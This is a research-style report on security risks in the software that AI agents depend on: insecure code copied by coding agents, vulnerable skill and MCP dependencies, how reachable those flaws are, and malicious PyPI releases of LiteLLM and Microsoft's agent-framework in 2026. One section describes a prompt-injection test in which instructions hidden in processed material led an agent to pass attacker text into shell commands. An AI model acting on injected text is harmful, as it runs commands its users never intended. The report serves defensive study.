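Coding agents may make repeated flaws more common. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each pair repeated the same task, but similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one version than in the other. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower when the existing code was insecure. In a separate test with 96 small web applications, insecure neighboring code lowered the share of solutions that were both correct and secure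 by only 3.4% compared with no neighboring code.

The larger figure comes from places where a serious memory flaw was already known to be possible, so it doesn't represent everyday programming. When the agents were asked to review their vulnerable code, they identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. In 76.5% of cases, their answer when asked why they had written it that way was that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. Telling them to be careful about security reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

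### What a maintainer who copies code has to do

A maintainer who copies source code needs to record which project and version it came from, and then follow that project's advisories. The maintainer can rarely install the project's fix directly, because the copy has usually changed since. Someone has to work out which mistake the fix corrects and make an equivalent change to the copy. The vLLM case was harder because vLLM's maintainers declined to fix the old engine, so SGLang's developers had no patch to adapt.

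It also makes sense to search the rest of the project for the same mistake, as SGLang's later flaws show. If two projects need the same code for a long time, they could move it into a shared package. A fix could then reach both through the resolver.

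## Skills and MCP servers, and whether an agent can reach the flaw

An agent can also run software that its developer never listed as a dependency. A user may add a skill by copying a folder, or connect an MCP server by adding a few lines to a settings file. Both can bring in packages with known vulnerabilities, and a scanner that reads only the application's dependency files will miss them. But a study of every skill in the largest public registry suggests that attackers could exploit very few of these vulnerabilities through the agent.

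### How an agent gets skills and servers

Users get skills from GitHub, software companies' catalogs, and registries such as ClawHub. A skill's instruction file usually includes commands with placeholders, such as `python3 convert.py "<file>"`. The model fills in the placeholders using the user's request or something it has read, such as an email, and then runs the command.

The skill format has no standard place to list dependencies, unlike the formats for Python and JavaScript packages. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,434,046 public skills. Only 1.4% had a field that could list dependencies, yet 36.6% needed a package, another skill or an outside service. Most skill authors mention these needs in the instructions or put an install command there. The researchers therefore built a tool that finds dependencies in ordinary text. On 500 hand-labeled skills,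 it found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were correct.

Some instructions use a script from the web instead of a named package, and that script may have no version number to compare with an advisory. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, the ClawHub study, estimated that 910 of the registry's 48,682 skills had risky install steps in their instruction files, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. Only about 40 had such steps in a separate install script, where a scanner is more likely to look.

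An application normally finds its MCP servers through a configuration file. The shop's file might look like this:

```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "orders": { "command": "npx", "args": ["orders-server"] },
    "mail":   { "url": "<address of the mail company's server>" }
  }
}
```

The first entry starts a local server. The application downloads `orders-server` and its dependencies from npm and runs them as a separate program with the user's access to files. The entry gives no version, so a new installation gets the newest release. The second entry connects to a remote server on the mail company's machines. The shop can't see or update that server's packages, but the mail company can fix a flaw for all its customers at once.

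*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* examined 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP servers. About 85% kept their list of servers in a file, but only 30.7% of these used the most common name, `mcp.json`. Nearly a quarter of the applications used a database, sometimes together with a file, and a few had the server's details in their source code. A scanner therefore can't rely on one file name to find MCP servers, the way it can rely on `package.json` for npm projects.

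### Libraries and flaws that MCP servers share

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected MCP servers from six online directories. More than half of the entries were placeholders, inactive copies or projects without working code, which left 8,060 servers. About 93% were written in JavaScript or Python, and many used the same few libraries. Python servers often used `pydantic` to check data formats and `requests` to fetch data over the web, while JavaScript and TypeScript servers often used `zod` and `axios` for the same tasks.

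Java servers had even less variety, because most used the Spring framework. In 2022, a flaw in Spring called SpringShell let attackers run code remotely, and a similar flaw could affect most Java servers. But there were only 126 Java servers, so a serious flaw in a popular npm or PyPI package could affect far more servers.

`pydantic` was also the largest hub among the agent frameworks in the earlier survey. A local MCP server usually has its own copy, though, so updating `pydantic` in the shop's application wouldn't update the server. Guo and colleagues counted the libraries that servers declared but didn't check for vulnerable versions, so their results show where a flaw could spread but not how many servers have one. They also found that 21.9% of the servers had not changed for over a year. If one of these pins a flawed version of a library, it will keep that version until someone updates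 the pin.

Most MCP software also depends on an official software development kit (SDK), a library that handles communication between an application and its servers. About 81% of the applications in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* used one. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes two flaws in the TypeScript SDK. CVE-2025-66414 let a malicious web page contact an MCP server running on the visitor's computer, and CVE-2026-0621 let certain text keep the program busy for a very long time. A developer could introduce either flaw into a server just by using the SDK.

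He and colleagues have also started to build a vulnerability database for MCP, which had none. They searched the CVE records for "MCP" and the protocol's full name, and found 108 usable records up to February 2026. In 72 of them, the initials stood for something else, such as a Linux driver. After further checks, 24 vulnerabilities remained: 11 in servers, 8 in the applications that use them, and 5 in SDKs. That is a small number for thousands of servers, probably because no one has examined most of this software.

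### Servers that change under the same name

A list of servers and their known flaws is useful only while the names still refer to the same software. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the official MCP registry in August 2026. It contained 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one published version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the names in the record stayed the same while a description or destination changed.

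Most silent changes are probably harmless. Rewritten descriptions were by far the most common kind of change, and many may just be clearer. The more serious cases are the 370 servers (4.2%) that moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the protocol doesn't notify applications that already use the server. Neither the application nor the registry can distinguish an owner changing hosting companies from an attacker taking over the entry.

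The registry doesn't record tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and what input it accepts. An operator can change a remote server's tools without publishing a new version, so the true rate of change is probably higher. The shop could pin the version of its local `orders-server`, but it can't pin the software behind the mail company's address.

Kraishan recommends that applications record each server's host and each package's hash, and alert the user when either changes. This would detect a server's move to another host, but not new code at the same address.

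Remote servers also disappear quickly. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 464 working servers on the public internet in one round of tests in July 2026, and 41.6% of them were gone three days later. Many may have been short-lived experiments with few users. Even so, a company that lists its remote servers once a year would have an inaccurate list for most of the year.

### Packages that come with other skills

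Skills change less visibly than remote servers, but they can also bring in software their users don't expect. A skill can include instructions to use another skill, which may need its own packages. In an extreme example from Jia and colleagues, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 refers to three other skills and no packages, but those three skills and their dependencies lead to 1,754 packages.

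Among the skills that used npm packages, 71.87% of the uses came through another skill, and for PyPI the share was 73.33%. For example, 1,495 skills directly required `rimraf`, an npm package that deletes folders, and 5,160 more had it only through skills they reused. Scanning each skill separately would have missed most of the skills that depend on `rimraf`.

These figures describe possible installations. An agent may never use the part of a skill that needs a particular package, and so may never install it.

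### Dependencies that are vulnerable from the start

The ClawHub study looked at versions as well as names. In March 2026 the researchers collected every skill in the registry, from 17,130 authors. Only 44.3% of the skills contained code, and most listed no dependencies. But 3,188 skills came with either an npm lock file or Python's equivalent list of requirements, and the researchers checked these with OSV-Scanner, a tool that compares versions with public advisories. The tool could identify exact versions for 3,128. Of these, 49.6% (1,555 skills) depended on a version with a known CVE.

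The same 1,555 skills are only 3.2% of the registry, but that percentage is misleadingly low because the total includes skills the scanner couldn't check, as if they were all safe. For instance, the scanner skipped 2,966 of the 4,259 skills with npm dependencies because they had no lock file.

A dependency is born vulnerable if its flaw was already public when the author published the skill. Of the 1,555 skills, 78.3% had at least one such dependency. This figure includes some versions that the authors never chose, because the scanner picks a version when a file gives only a package name or a minimum version. A better measure of authors' decisions comes from the 762 skills whose authors had pinned a vulnerable version. In 435 of them (57.1%), a pinned version was born vulnerable.

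When a CVE was public before the author published the skill, it had been public for a median of 676 days. A fixed release already existed in 98.6% of the cases where an advisory was out, so nearly all of these authors could have avoided the flaw by choosing a newer version.

The researchers contrast this with an earlier study of npm, in which 93% of CVEs entered packages' dependency trees before anyone had disclosed them. Comparing that with the 78.3% figure exaggerates the difference, because a skill with dozens of flaws counts as born vulnerable if just one of them was already public. If we count each flaw in each skill separately, the gap is still very large, with 58.5% already public when they entered ClawHub skills, compared with about 7% for npm packages.

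### How frozen package lists spread old versions

Many of the old Python versions came from a command called `pip freeze`, which lists every package in a Python installation with its exact version. Developers use it so others can recreate a working setup. If they run it on a whole computer instead of a clean environment for one project, the list also includes packages the project never uses.

Skills on ClawHub had 1,350 exact pins to Python package versions with known vulnerabilities, and 1,158 of them (85.8%) came from lists of this kind by five authors. One author copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills, which accounted for 1,092 of the pins. The number of vulnerable pins is therefore weak evidence of how most authors choose versions.

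The 57.1% figure is less sensitive to this because it counts skills, and those 40 make up less than a tenth of the 435. The median of 676 days is taken over skill-CVE pairs, so a skill with a long frozen list affects it much more than a skill with one old package.

Other skills don't restrict the versions of the packages they depend on. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) counted 156 such skills in a sample of 1,218.

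The old lists also spread when authors copy each other's skills. The ClawHub study found 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills, and about a fifth of the groups contained skills by more than one author. Correcting the original skill leaves the copies unchanged, as with copied source code.

Six months after the first scan, the researchers checked the skills that were still listed. Of the original vulnerability alerts whose status they could determine, 88.7% still applied, and skill authors had updated or removed the dependency in only 1.7%. By then, 55% of the affected skills had a new version, so many authors were still maintaining their skills but changing other things. A flaw that was public before the skill existed may never prompt a new advisory, so an author who missed the first one has little reason to look again.

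### Two levels of reachability

The ClawHub researchers tested at two levels whether the vulnerable dependencies were reachable. Package reachability means that the skill imports the vulnerable package when it runs. Vulnerable-function reachability also requires that input from the agent can reach the flawed function in the copy of the package that the skill loads.

Suppose the shop uses a skill that resizes product photos with the image library Pillow, and its frozen list also includes a web server. The skill never imports the web server, so flaws in that package fail the first test. It imports Pillow but never calls Pillow's function for calculating with images, so a flaw in that function fails the second test.

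In ordinary software, the developer writes the calls to a library, and a call graph can often show where the input to those calls comes from. With a skill, the model writes the command while the agent is running, and an email or web page may influence what it writes. The researchers therefore treated every value that the agent could pass to a skill as a possible entry point for an attacker.

| Test | How the researchers carried it out | Skills that remained |
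|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerable version | OSV-Scanner compared each version with public advisories | 1,555 |
| Package reachability | A reviewer read the code and ignored packages used only for development or testing, or never imported | 627 |
| Vulnerable-function reachability | For each advisory, a reviewer noted the flawed function, the input that triggers it and any other conditions, then looked for a path from the agent's input | 47 |

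The 47 skills are 3.0% of the 1,555. A second reviewer repeated the last test on 50 skills and got the same result for 49.

Most alerts could be ruled out for simple reasons. Of the 21,012 combinations of a skill and a CVE that the researchers counted, 44% involved a package the skill never imported, and another 32% involved packages used only for development or testing. A scanner could remove many of these alerts without working out how an attack would happen.

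Even the 47 remaining skills were mostly at low risk. Fifteen had a flaw in `requests` that could reveal a password, but only if the user's computer had a particular password file. Others could crash or get stuck in a loop. Only five had a more serious reachable flaw, such as one that could let an attacker run code or read files outside the intended folder.

The 3.0% falls between the 1.2% in the Java study and the 8% of dependents (312 of 3,831) that could reach a flaw in a bundled library. The three studies defined a path differently and covered different flaws, so the order means little, but all three found that most dependents never reach the vulnerable code.

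### Flaws in the skills' own code

The researchers also looked for first-party flaws, which are mistakes in the skill's own code. They searched for places where a skill used input from the agent as part of a system command or as program code. Their tools flagged 848 skills, and a manual review confirmed 315 of them.

One of these skills divides e-books into chapters. It sends parts of the book to a language model, asks for a Python function that finds the chapters, and runs whatever code the model returns. Text hidden in the book could influence that code, much as an attacker's prompt could influence the code that LlamaIndex ran. Updating the skill's dependencies wouldn't remove the danger, because the skill's author intended it to run code the model writes.

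To see which flaws would work in practice, the researchers reproduced 40 flagged cases in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful code can't do damage. They passed harmless test input directly to each skill. The input triggered 21 of the 22 first-party flaws but none of the 14 flaws in dependencies. In eight of the 14, the skill never imported the package, never called the flawed function, or didn't let the agent's input affect the relevant value. Five others also had no path to the flaw. The last, in the web library `aiohttp`, could be reached only by someone connecting over the network, not through the agent.

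Fourteen cases are too few to estimate precisely how many dependency flaws are reachable. If one in ten were, a random sample of 14 would still contain no reachable flaws about 23% of the time. The sample also wasn't random, because the researchers chose half of the 40 cases to cover different types of flaw. The code review of all the affected skills is much stronger evidence that reachable dependency flaws are rare.

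The result of 21 out of 22 shows that the flaws are real once the attacker's input reaches them. However, the sandbox test skipped the agent, which might change the input or never use the skill.

### What happened with a live agent

For a more realistic test, the researchers gave an agent 200 of the skills their tools had flagged for first-party flaws. They hid instructions in material the agent had to process, a form of prompt injection, and checked whether a harmless test command ran.

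The command ran with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%), but the skill was rarely responsible. In 95 cases, the agent put the attacker's text into a command line without protecting it, and the shell, the program that interprets commands, ran part of it before the skill started. This happened with 56 skills that had no confirmed flaw.

The researchers then repeated the 97 successful attacks with a different tool that passes each value to the skill as plain data, without a shell. The test command ran in only ten cases, all of them skills with a confirmed flaw. By this measure, the attack reached a flaw in the skill itself in 5.0% of the original 200. Changing how the agent runs commands would therefore have stopped far more of these attacks than updating dependencies or repairing the skills.

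The agent used `gpt-4o-mini`, a small model from 2024, so the 48.5% rate may be very different for the agents people use now. In a small trial, the larger GPT-4o refused input that was obviously code but still passed on values that looked ordinary. A better model might refuse more attacks, but it might also carry out some that failed here, since 18 of the 200 failed only because a package was missing, and a more capable agent could install it.

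The 3.0% figure for dependencies came from reading code, so the choice of model doesn't affect it. But the figure assumes that the agent uses a skill only through the skill's own scripts. Coding agents can also write new scripts that use packages already on the computer, and those scripts might call flawed functions that the skill never calls. The study didn't test for this.

### Which flaws to fix first

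The ClawHub study advises registries to rank first-party flaws above dependency alerts, and to drop alerts for packages that a skill never imports or uses only in development. Dropping those alerts is easy to support because they make up most of the total. Good evidence also supports ranking first-party flaws higher for skills. The researchers confirmed 315 skills with a first-party flaw that could let an attacker run code, compared with 47 that had a reachable dependency flaw. In five of those 47, the dependency flaw was of a serious type.

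In theory, an attacker could use a flaw in a skill to reach a vulnerable package. The researchers found 36 skills with both kinds of flaw and checked each one. In none of them would reaching the package have helped an attacker, because the skill's own flaw already let the attacker run code.

*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026), a separate audit of more popular skills, also found many first-party problems. The audit scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories with skills. Three analysts confirmed 53 of the scanner's 59 findings, including skills that let outside text control commands or bypassed the user's approval. Ten of the vulnerabilities were of medium or high severity.

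The scanner also found two problems that existed only when an agent used certain skills together. In one, a skill that retrieved past conversations could pass private text to one that sent Slack messages. Each skill was reasonable by itself, so neither a dependency scanner nor a review of one skill at a time would have found the problem.

In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. In 81.13% of the vulnerabilities, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation, such as a database query or system command. This is weak evidence for putting first-party flaws (those in a server's own code) first, because advisories normally list a flaw under the package that contains it. A collection of advisories about MCP servers will therefore contain mostly first-party flaws, however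 many vulnerable dependencies the servers have.

Attackers can also reach servers without going through the agent. The ClawHub researchers gave little weight to flaws that can overload or crash a server, because skills rarely act as servers. Those flaws matter more for MCP servers. In the TypeScript SDK flaw that let a web page contact a local server, the attacker's input came from the browser. A team that applied the 3.0% figure to its MCP servers could easily underestimate the risk.

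Even for skills, the dependency results are far from complete. The scanner could check only 3,128 of the 48,682, and it looked only at each skill's own files. It would have missed packages that a skill mentions only in its instructions and packages that it gets through another skill, which are the majority according to Jia and colleagues. Nobody has measured how many of those packages are vulnerable or reachable.

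The ranking also makes less sense for a widely used package. The 315 first-party flaws are in 315 different skills, and each author has to fix their own, but a flaw in a widely used package lets attackers look for the same weakness in many skills. For example, 6,655 skills depend on `rimraf` directly or through other skills. If 3% of them could reach a serious flaw in it, about 200 would be exposed at once. A registry should investigate a flaw like that immediately, even if most of the alerts are harmless.

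An expert may need hours to confirm a first-party flaw, but a registry can automatically compare pinned versions with an advisory database. The ClawHub researchers recommend running this comparison when an author publishes a skill. This seems a sensible addition to their ranking, because the author is already working on the skill at that point and a fixed version nearly always exists. Reviewers could then spend their time on the skills' own code.

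This order of priorities applies only to accidental flaws. The researchers excluded three advisories from their reachability tests because they concerned malicious releases, which can do harm even if the skill never calls the package.

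## Malicious releases of agent packages

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, but an attacker can reach far more machines by adding harmful code to a package that people already use. In 2026, attackers did this twice to the model gateway LiteLLM and once to Microsoft's agent framework.

### How a malicious release spreads

An attack of this kind has four steps:

1. The attacker gains the ability to publish. PyPI accepts uploads from any program that holds the right token, a string of characters that works like a password. Maintainers often keep tokens in a continuous integration (CI) system, which builds and tests their software automatically. An attacker who gets code into that system can copy the tokens.
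2. Programs that let their dependency versions float get the new version at their next fresh installation.
3. The harmful code runs, usually when a program loads the package or when Python starts.
4. The code sends the attacker any passwords, keys and tokens it finds. If one of them belongs to the maintainer of another package, the attacker can go back to step 1 with that package.

All three attacks used a Python feature that runs code at start-up. When Python starts, it reads every file ending in `.pth` in the folder where it keeps installed packages. These files normally tell Python where to look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. A package with a malicious `.pth` file can therefore run its code whenever any Python program starts in the same environment, including programs that don't use the package.

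PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the fourth step as a cycle that continues as long as it yields more credentials. Build machines are good targets because they may hold publishing tokens.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

In the first attack on LiteLLM, attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. This exposed LiteLLM's publishing token, which they used to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March.

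| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They publish 1.82.8, which adds a `.pth` file |
| 11:48 | Researchers at the company FutureSearch discover the malware |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives its first report |
| 12:44 | The attackers flood the public discussion of the malware with spam and close it |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, which stops further installations |
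| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI delete both versions |

The times of the discovery and the spam come from Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). PyPI published durations instead of clock times, so PyPI's figures in the table are measured from the first upload.

HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the harmful code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module, which works as a gateway server. Version 1.82.8 also used a `.pth` file that could run the code whenever Python started. This made the attack more powerful but led to its discovery, because the file started another copy of Python, which read the same file and started another, and so on until FutureSearch's machine crashed.

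*My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, used Anthropic's model Claude to confirm it. They downloaded a fresh copy of LiteLLM 1.82.8 into an isolated container and found the malicious file in it. Claude also suggested an address to send the report to.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives about 40 minutes. PyPI, which runs the registry, measured 2 hours and 32 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives roughly three hours.

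The 40-minute figure is almost certainly too low. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which would average nearly 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute across all its versions.

Some of the downloads came through other packages. Integrity360 lists several projects that depend on LiteLLM, including the agent framework CrewAI and the machine-learning platform MLflow. Nobody seems to have counted how many of their users received a malicious version. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users of the official container image were not affected because the image pins its dependencies.

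LiteLLM paused releases until 30 March, when it published a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments. It also adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives a project's build system a short-lived token, so a thief who copies the token has very little time to use it.

Tokens exposed through Trivy also led to malicious releases of `telnyx`, a package for the communications company Telnyx. Those releases stayed online even longer, for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

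### LiteLLM in October 2026

The October attackers took over the system that publishes LiteLLM, so they did not need a PyPI token. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A configuration file containing a master key goes into a public LiteLLM repository. LiteLLM soon removes the file but doesn't revoke the key |
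| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter an experimental platform for coding agents and copies a GitHub token from it |
| 21 October, about 11:40 | LiteLLM's own pipeline publishes the malicious version 1.107.0 |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff notice |
| 13:23 | The version becomes unavailable on PyPI |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the container images |

The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes. LiteLLM had given the platform a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organization, although a limited account would have been enough. The attacker could now change any of LiteLLM's repositories, and used that access to steal tokens from two engineers as well.

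The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository. The change didn't get the approval it needed, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection that required approval.

Normally, a release also needs approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start it and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have allowed the attacker to remove the rule anyway, so keeping it might only have made the attack easier to notice.

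Trusted Publishing couldn't stop this attack, because the upload came from LiteLLM's build system. The pipeline also signed the malicious release, so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid.

LiteLLM version 1.107.0 was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users. The container images were available for 50 minutes longer, partly because the LiteLLM team had to wake the people who could remove them.

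Container images have tags, labels that a publisher can move from one image to another. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the tags `latest` and `main-stable` both pointed to malicious images that day. A user who chose the "stable" tag to be cautious could therefore have received the malware. In March, by contrast, the official image had protected its users.

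The malware ran every time Python started and stole cloud credentials, saved passwords, and the model-provider keys in the gateway's database. It also installed a back door. There seems to be no public record of how many people downloaded it or which dependents it reached.

To regain control, LiteLLM blocked further releases, removed all but one account from its GitHub organization and began revoking all its tokens. Affected users had to delete the malicious files, reinstall an older version, and then replace every secret their machines could read.

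### Microsoft's agent-framework in November 2026

The package `agent-framework` is a meta-package, meaning it mainly installs the other packages that make up Microsoft's framework. On 17 November 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of it. The times below are from the security firm StepSecurity, as reported in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
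|---|---|
| 20:35 | The attacker publishes version 1.26.1 |
| 21:06 | PyPI quarantines it |
| 21:08 | The attacker publishes version 1.26.2 |
| 21:16 | PyPI quarantines that too |

The two versions were available for a total of about 39 minutes. The attacker uploaded the second version two minutes after PyPI blocked the first. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that removing a release doesn't stop the attacker from publishing another. The second version also used different file names, so searching a machine for only the first set would have missed it.

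Microsoft has not explained how the attacker gained access. In its statement of 25 November, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), the company confirmed that someone uploaded both versions without authorization. It also said that the malicious code was never in its repository, although it had taken the repository offline as a precaution.

McCarthy, Piper and Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, a report for the security firm Wiz, found no GitHub release matching version 1.26.1. Microsoft normally publishes a source archive and a new core package with each version, but 1.26.1 came only as a wheel and still used the core package from 1.26.0. The attacker probably built the file elsewhere and uploaded it straight to PyPI, possibly with a stolen token.

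Applications kept working normally because the malicious versions installed the genuine core package. The core package was unaffected, so developers who had listed only the parts of the framework they needed were safe. Taylor lists three groups who may have received the malware: people who installed or upgraded without pinning a version, those whose build systems had no pin or lock file, and those who accepted an automated update to either malicious version.

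Most of the credentials the malware looked for were for Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and for build systems. Microsoft advised anyone who had installed either version to treat the whole machine or container as compromised, rebuild it from a clean image and replace every credential it could reach. Going back to 1.26.0 in the same environment isn't enough. KBY Technologies reports that even uninstalling the package with pip could run the malware again, because pip is a Python program and Python reads the `.pth` file when it starts.

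### The May 2026 campaign

A campaign in May shows how credentials stolen in one attack can enable the next. According to a notice by LiteLLM, the campaign began to spread widely on 11 May, when attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One was version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, Mistral AI's library for calling its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through the library.

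Snyk's *durabletask pypi supply chain attack* names `guardrails-ai`, a library that checks a language model's inputs and outputs, as another target of the campaign. The reports about Mistral AI and Guardrails AI come from other companies, so they are weaker evidence than the maintainers' own accounts of the LiteLLM and Microsoft attacks.

Credentials stolen on 11 May helped the attackers publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor, a week later, according to press reports summarized by the SANS Internet Storm Center. The attackers also published three malicious versions of `durabletask`, a Microsoft package for Azure, within 35 minutes. StepSecurity reports that the attackers had stolen the package's publishing credentials and that Microsoft has confirmed the compromise. Wiz has not linked this attack to the one on `agent-framework` six months later.

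By the end of that week, several security firms had reported that the attackers' code was public and that others were running modified versions of it. Later attacks that look similar may therefore have come from different people.

### Hours online and months in use

Malicious releases usually last a much shorter time than accidental flaws. In March, PyPI offered the malicious LiteLLM versions for about two and a half hours. By comparison, the Java projects that adopted a security fix and showed no sign of using Dependabot took a median of 110.6 days to adopt it.

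LiteLLM had both malware and an accidental flaw at the same time. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, describe the flaw, CVE-2026-42208, which was in the code that checks users' keys. It could let an attacker interfere with the gateway's database, and it affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. That range includes 1.82.6, the last version before the March attack, and 1.83.0, the malware-free version released afterwards. A user who went back to 1.82.6 and stayed there avoided the malware but still had the flaw.

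The harm can also outlast the malicious release's short time online. A stolen key works until someone revokes it, and LiteLLM's master key still worked 136 days after it became public. A container built during the attack can keep running the malicious code for months, and a company's internal mirror may keep supplying the bad version after PyPI has removed it.

### Estimating the number of victims

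Three quantities determine roughly how many copies of a malicious version people download:

```
malicious downloads  =  installs per minute
                        × minutes online
                        × share of installs that float
```

PyPI used the March figures to estimate the share of installs that take the newest version instead of a pinned one. LiteLLM has 15 to 20 million installs in a typical week, or about 1,700 a minute, which gives about 258,000 in 152 minutes. PyPI counted a little over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, so about 46% of installs took the newest version. PyPI gives the range as 40–50%.

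This percentage depends on the normal download rate, which is uncertain. Snyk reports 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 2,400 a minute, which would lower the share to a third. PyPI's calculation also assumes that people installed LiteLLM at an average rate during those hours.

The other two attacks have no published download counts, but the March share gives a rough idea of their size:

| Release | Installs per minute | Minutes on PyPI | Share that float | Malicious downloads |
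|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 1,700 | 152 | 46% | 119,000 (counted) |
| LiteLLM, October | 1,700 (assumed) | 104 | 46% (assumed) | About 81,000 |
| `agent-framework`, November | 4 | 39 | 46% (assumed) | About 70 |

The October estimate could be too high if many users started pinning LiteLLM after March, and it leaves out the container images. The November figure is based on Wiz's count of 41,000 downloads a week.

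The March attack on LiteLLM lasted about four times as long as the agent-framework attack, but it led to an estimated 1,700 times as many downloads, mostly because LiteLLM is more popular. A popular package needs a much faster response than an obscure one to keep the number of victims equally low.

Faster removal and fewer floating installs would each have reduced downloads of the malicious copies of LiteLLM in March. PyPI took 72 minutes to quarantine LiteLLM after the first report, and acting immediately would have prevented about 56,000 downloads. If only 10% of installs had floated, there would have been about 26,000 downloads instead of 119,000. Lock files reduce the share of floating installs, and a waiting period before installing new releases has a similar effect.

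### Why downloads are not infections

A download count can be higher than the number of infected machines. A build system may install the same package dozens of times a day, and security companies download new releases to examine them. In some installations, the harmful code never runs. A program that used LiteLLM 1.82.7 only as a library, without loading the proxy module, would not have triggered it.

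The count can also be too low. A company's mirror may download a package once and pass it on to hundreds of machines, and one container image can run in many places.

The estimate of 70 downloads for the November attack can be checked against the stolen data the malware sent out, which is rarely possible. The data went to an address on a free public service, and Wiz confirmed that the service had captured at most 50 requests. The two figures are close, but this may be partly luck, because one machine could send data every time Python started, while others may have tried to send it and failed. Even a single request could contain working keys to a company's cloud account and build system.

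These cases also include only attacks that someone detected, so the average time online across all malicious releases may be longer than they suggest. FutureSearch found the March malware after a programming mistake by the attackers crashed a machine. Without that mistake, the malicious versions might have stayed online much longer. An attacker who steals data from only a few chosen targets could avoid notice for weeks.

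## Pinning, lock files and waiting periods

PyPI's figures for March suggest that nearly half of all LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. Developers can avoid this with four controls. People often call all four "pinning", but they fix different things.

### What each control fixes

| Control | What is fixed | What can still change | Python | npm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin direct dependencies | The version of each package the developer names | Every transitive dependency | `S==1.4` in the project's dependency file | `"S": "1.4.0"` in `package.json` |
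| Lock the whole graph | The version of every package | The files published under those versions | A complete `pip freeze` list | `package-lock.json` |
| Lock with file hashes | Every version and the contents of every file | Nothing, until someone regenerates the lock file | `pylock.toml`, uv and Poetry lock files, or pip's `--require-hashes` | `package-lock.json`, which normally includes hashes |
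| Refuse young releases | A minimum age for new versions | Any version old enough to qualify | pip 26.1, uv 0.9.17, Poetry 2.4.0 or later | npm 11.10.0 or later |

Suppose the shop pins only its framework, gateway and tool library. The version of S can still change between installations, because the developer never named S. If all three packages accept `S>=1.2`, tomorrow's installation can include a malicious S 1.7.

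A lock file keeps new versions of dependencies from being installed automatically. The command `npm ci` installs exactly the versions in the lock file and stops with an error if the file doesn't match the project's constraints. This protection ends whenever someone regenerates the lock file, because the resolver then looks for the newest allowed versions again.

Hashes matter because one release can have several files. An attacker with a stolen PyPI token could add a malicious wheel to an old release that many programs have pinned, and pip normally installs a wheel instead of building from source. With `--require-hashes`, pip rejects any file whose hash isn't on the developer's list. PyPI also limits this attack by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old. *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026) includes this rule among three changes that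 leave attackers less time to act.

Hashes would have added no protection in the attacks on LiteLLM and `agent-framework`, which all used new version numbers. A hash also shows only that a file matches the one the developer locked. If the developer made the lock file during an attack, installs from it will keep including the malware for as long as the malicious file is available.

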